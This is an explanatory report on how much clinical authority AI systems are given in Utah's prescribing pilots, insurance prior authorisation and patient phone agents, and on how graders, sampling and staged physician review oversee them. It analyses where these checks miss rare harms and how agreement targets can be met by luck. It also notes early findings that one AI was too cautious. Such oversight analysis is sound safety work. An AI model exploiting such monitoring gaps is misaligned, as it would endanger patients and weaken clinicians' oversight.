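A few services have published which decisions their software may make alone and which go to a clinician. The most detailed accounts come from Utah, which lets companies test AI prescribing under supervision. Physicians check every prescription at first, then withdraw in stages.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company and one product for 12 months, if the regulator of the relevant profession agrees. The first prescribing pilot began in October 2025 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms.

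The AI checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the medicine's label and a database of prescriptions. It then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. If the information conflicts or the case looks complex, it passes the request to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The AI can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

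An LLM judge also reviews every conversation. The benchmarks in the agreement include how often physicians agree with the AI, the share of requests the AI approves, and patient satisfaction, but not the judge's catch rate.

Two later pilots are similar. Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, and the Utah Department of Commerce has summarised the terms. Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the schedule Nolla announced.

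| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, with two physicians for each |
| Physicians review every case after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | A random sample each month | 10% a month |
| Agreement needed to advance | One of several benchmarks | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

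Each pilot also has hard stops, fixed conditions that end the AI's authority over a case. Legion's AI must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts or mania, or who is pregnant. Nolla's AI may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments. It must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A severe adverse event sends the whole service back to full physician review.

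### What 100 or 500 reviewed cases can show

The early stages will reveal a fault that affects one patient in ten, but they provide little evidence about rare harm. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful prescriptions if reviewers find none. It also gives the chance that they would find at least one, for two possible true rates. The calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful prescription.

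| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if none is harmful | Chance of seeing one if the rate is 1 in 1,000 | If the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% | 1% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% | 5% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 71% | 12% |

Nolla must also have no serious adverse events before it can advance. In the first stage, this requirement is a weak test of the AI, because two physicians should stop a dangerous prescription before the patient gets it. How often the physicians disagree with the AI, and why, is better evidence at that stage.

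As with other agreement figures, software that approved every request would pass Legion's first target if physicians would refuse fewer than 2% of the requests. An AI could also easily meet the target by luck. If physicians would disagree with 2% of its decisions in the long run, it would still have a 44% chance of passing the first 250 cases. The problem would almost certainly show up in the next 1,000 cases, but only after the prescriptions had gone out.

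Hard stops get even less testing, since few patients trigger them. If five of Nolla's first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. Invented or stored cases are better for testing hard stops. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That many cases could put a much tighter bound on the miss rate if independent physicians had judged the results, though stored cases can't show how real patients answer questions or photograph their own faces.

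The monthly sample is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is harmful. Over a year, monthly 10% samples have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12 harmful prescriptions, and 5% samples have a 46% chance. Nolla's physicians also review every case with an escalation or a side effect, which should find more errors.

Utah has corrected a flaw in the original schedule. Doctronic's formulary lists 192 drugs and combinations in nine classes, from vitamins to blood thinners, and full physician review could at first have ended after 250 prescriptions of any kind. If 2% of those had been for blood thinners, physicians would have checked only about five blood thinner prescriptions. Now each group of drugs needs 250 reviewed prescriptions and the state's approval before full review ends. If the groups are the formulary's nine classes,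 as the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* suggests, that means 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. The state also removed two drugs, including flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous heart rhythms.

*Healthcare AI*, a slide deck from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that, in early results, physicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with one another, the AI tended to be too cautious, and most disagreements carried mild risk. The slides give no figures, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation.

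The schedule seems reasonable for acne creams, because a wrong choice rarely does lasting damage and reviewers can correct it within a week. It provides much weaker evidence for renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are both on Doctronic's list. Even after 250 renewals of these drugs without harm, a harm rate of 1 in 100 would still be plausible.

### Anterior and the right to refuse

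In insurance, whether a clinician reviews a case depends on the software's answer. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) describes the system at Anterior, a company that handles prior authorisation, in which an American insurer decides in advance whether to pay for a treatment. Anterior's AI reads the patient's records, answers the questions in the insurer's guideline, and either approves the request or sends it to a clinician.

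Anterior uses a grader to score its AI's answers before they reach the insurer, without a reference answer. If the grader's confidence is high enough, the answer goes to the insurer. A doubtful case can go to a different and perhaps more expensive model, a clinician on call at Anterior, or the insurer's own staff. Anterior decides which cases reviewers should see first by combining the grader's confidence with the cost of the procedure, the risk of bias and past error rates.

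One of Lovejoy's examples shows how subtle the errors can be. To apply a guideline, the AI had to determine whether a patient had ever had a brain scan "suspicious for" multiple sclerosis. It found a scan consistent with the disease and answered yes. The correct answer was no, because doctors had already diagnosed the patient, so the disease was no longer just suspected.

Lovejoy reports that Anterior reviews tens of thousands of cases with fewer than ten clinical experts, and that its AI reviews agreed with human ones 94% of the time, compared with 95% between humans. These are the company's own figures, given without a description of the sample. The percentages measure only agreement, so the share of wrong answers that Anterior's grader catches is unknown.

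California requires part of this division by law. Under Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the matter may decide that care is not medically necessary. AI may not deny, delay or modify care for lack of medical necessity, but insurers can still automate approvals. The ban on delay also matters for a pipeline like Anterior's, because waiting too long for a reviewer can harm a patient as a refusal would.

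### Hippocratic AI's tiers

Hippocratic AI makes a telephone agent that gives patients education, follow-up calls and administrative help, but no diagnoses. *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*, by the company's chief medical officer (Bhimani, 2025), describes how the company tested successive versions of the agent. 5,969 nurses and 265 physicians evaluated 307,038 calls and flagged possible errors. The company's own nurses reviewed the flags first, and physicians adjudicated those that needed it.

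This saves physicians' time, but an error that the first evaluator overlooks never reaches the later tiers. The company reports these results:

| Version | Correct advice | Potential for minor harm | Potential for severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris 1.0 | 96.79% | 1.32% | 0.06% |
| Polaris 2.0 | 98.75% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Polaris 3.0 | 99.38% | 0.07% | 0.00% |

The figures don't prove Bhimani's conclusion that the company has eliminated severe harm concerns. The rate of severe errors rose between the first two versions while overall accuracy improved, so accuracy is a poor guide to the worst errors. Even if all 307,038 calls had used the newest version and evaluators had found no severe errors, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100,000.

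The company says more than 95% of patient calls now run on "auto-pilot". Apart from the company's continuing monitoring, the clinicians had finished their work before these calls began, so the protection depends on how closely real calls resemble the tested ones.

### Principles for drawing the line

Utah's office says that the greater the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the state is to test the use. Utah applies this rule to whole categories before any patient arrives, so a ban on oral acne drugs, for example, works even if the AI misjudges the patient. MedVAL's risk levels also sort by severity, but a grader assigns them case by case and may get them wrong.

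Whether an error can be reversed depends partly on when it is found. Nolla's physicians review cases at least weekly in the second stage, which is soon enough to replace an unsuitable cream. The same review would be too late for the patient with the blood thinner if her operation came three days after the reply, though it could still protect later patients.

California's law instead divides the work by the type of error software could make. Wrongly approving a scan usually means the insurer pays for something unnecessary, as it might have in Lovejoy's example, while wrongly refusing one may leave the patient without care. It is therefore sensible to let software approve requests but require a clinician to make every refusal.

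Prescribing pilots have the same structure, but the protection is weaker. Doctronic's AI can approve a renewal alone and sends doubtful requests to a physician, but if it wrongly approves one, the patient gets a drug that may hurt them. A hospital has to work out which answer is dangerous for each task. For messages to patients, it might let software advise someone to book an appointment, but not tell them that a symptom can wait.

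Anterior's main principle is the grader's confidence. This scales well, since reviewers' time goes to the doubtful cases, and it needs no list of categories. But it fails when the grader is confident and wrong, so it should only sort outputs that the other principles would let through, as in the router described earlier. These invented examples show how the principles might work together:

| Output | May software release it alone? | Deciding reason |
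|---|---|---|
| Directions to the car park | Yes, if the grader is confident | Little harm |
| Advice to book a routine appointment | Yes, if the grader is confident | A mistake costs a visit |
| Advice that chest pain can wait | No | Severe harm, and the dangerous direction |
| Change to an acne cream | Yes, with review within a week | Time to correct it |
| When to stop a blood thinner before surgery | No | Severe harm, and little time to correct it |

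### A scale of autonomy

In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) propose grading how much authority software has for each combination of task and action, rather than for a whole product. One assistant can therefore have several levels of authority.

| Level | What the software does |
|---|---|
| A0 | Gives information |
| A1 | Gives advice |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise for that case |
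| A3 | Acts within set limits without a person authorising each case |
| A4 | Manages care and adapts its own approach |

The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2, where software starts to prepare orders that a system could carry out, and between A2 and A3, where it starts to act without anyone approving the individual case. Nolla's first stage would be A2 on this scale. Its second would be A3 because a physician still reads every case, but only after the prescription.

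On this scale, a reply that a clinician must approve is at A2. If a grader may send it straight to the patient, the reply moves to A3, however good the grader is. Many hospitals would describe such a grader as an added safety check, but it adds a check only where replies would otherwise go out unchecked. Where clinicians would otherwise read every reply, the hospital is delegating a decision to the grader.

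Liu and Liu propose that a hospital write down what the software may do and under which conditions, and base that authority on evidence from the place where the software is used. If the conditions are no longer met, the software drops to a lower level or stops. They regard greater autonomy as optional, and they say independent researchers still have to test whether people would classify systems consistently. The scale measures only authority, so the car park reply and the blood-thinner reply get the same level if both go out unread, and severity has to be judged separately.

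### Decision support, oversight and documentation rules

US federal law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

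The exemption covers software for professionals, not for patients. Utah's office says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority. State permission therefore doesn't determine whether federal device rules apply to a product like Nolla's, which analyses photographs and prescribes to patients directly.

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The oversight must match the system's risk and autonomy. The act doesn't require a clinician to read every output. Remote biometric identification is the one case where two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

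The act originally set 2 August 2027 as the date for these duties to apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the date to August 2028, so hospitals and developers need to check which date applies to their product.

In its April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects clinicians to check the drafts. A pipeline that filed notes once they passed automated grading, without a clinician reading them, would conflict with this. NHS England also treats software that summarises a consultation, rather than only transcribing it, as likely to be a medical device.

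### Is the grader itself a device?

Neither the US exemption nor the AI Act mentions graders as a category, so how the rules treat a grader depends on what it is for. If a developer uses one only to count a generator's errors before release, it affects no individual patient's care and is unlikely to count as a medical device. Regulators may still care whether it works, because developers will offer its results as evidence. Pennic (2026) reports in *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* that the FDA is paying for research, using a million examinations, on groups of LLM graders that assess AI-written radiology reports.

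When a grader flags an output during live screening and a clinician checks it against the record, the arrangement resembles exempt decision support. If the grader passes medical advice to a patient, no clinician reviews the basis for that advice, so the exemption would probably not apply. A regulator would then probably examine the generator and the grader together. A grader that screens only non-medical replies, such as those about parking, has no medical purpose.

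Graders could also be regulated under the AI Act, which defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function for a product, or whose failure endangers people's health. A grader that decides which medical advice reaches patients seems to fit that definition, and could therefore be high-risk if the product it protects is a device that needs outside assessment. Regulators and courts have yet to settle how these rules apply to clinical graders, so a hospital that builds its own can't be sure the grader is exempt just because it only checks another system's work.

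### Who answers for an output no clinician saw

Utah addresses liability in its contract with Nolla. Every prescription is issued under the name and licence of a physician at the company, even in the later stages, when that physician may not have seen it. The company must carry insurance that covers AI errors or have the means to pay claims itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients keep the right to sue, because the state waives only its own enforcement of certain licensing rules.

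Naming a physician ensures that an injured patient has someone to claim against, but that physician may not be able to do much to prevent the injury. A physician who helped write the AI's protocol and can suspend it has real control, whereas one who only supplies a licence number does not. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* cites an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, which found that the Doctronic pilot had meaningful guardrails but left questions of accountability unresolved and launched with limited evidence.

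Most hospitals have no such agreement, so courts would apply the ordinary law on negligence and defective products. In the EU, a new product liability directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. A court reviewing a harmful reply might ask who chose the threshold, what catch rate they had measured and whether anyone audited the outputs that passed. A hospital should record the answers and name the people responsible before it sends any replies that no clinician has read.

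### Should a clinician read everything?

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. They objected that the AI would authorise renewals without the clinical oversight that patients need. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

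That reply covers the pilot's first stage but not the later ones, which were the board's real concern. It also supports the board's case, since the state defended the pilot's safety by citing the safeguard that the pilot is meant to remove. The state also argued that the pilot can advance only after consistent results, that sampling will continue and that the state can cancel the agreement. The medical board has since set up a working group to review new proposals.

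Clinicians have reasons to read every output even if they trust the AI. A clinician may know something that isn't in the record, and can notice errors that nobody thought to include in a rubric. Full review also removes the need to audit outputs that passed grading.

People who favour selective review argue that clinicians have too little time to check everything. In Lovejoy's staffing example, a clinician can do 100 reviews a day, so reviewing 10,000 daily decisions would take 100 clinicians. If a company had ten, each would have to approve 1,000 decisions a day, or about one every 29 seconds over eight hours. Hardly anyone can compare a message with a patient's record that quickly. Reviewers would also take responsibility for errors they had little chance of finding.

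Patients also lose out if scarce clinicians spend their days on routine cases. The Department of Commerce says that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Fadul similarly points out that dermatologists could be treating melanoma instead of ordinary acne. These are good reasons to look for tasks that software can take over, but they don't show that a particular grader is safe enough to take them over.

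Clinicians are known to read AI drafts inattentively. This only partly supports the case for selective review, because graders miss most facts omitted from clinical notes. Someone who met the patient may catch more of these omissions, even when reading hurriedly.

A hospital can compare having clinicians read every output with having them read only flagged ones, using the same planted errors and the same number of clinician hours for each. It should count the results separately for omissions, wrong doses and other serious errors, because selective review could catch more errors overall but miss more of those most likely to kill. It also needs to measure the time per output when clinicians read everything. If a rule requires clinicians to approve every output but doesn't provide the hours for this, they can comply by clicking "approve" without reading the outputs.
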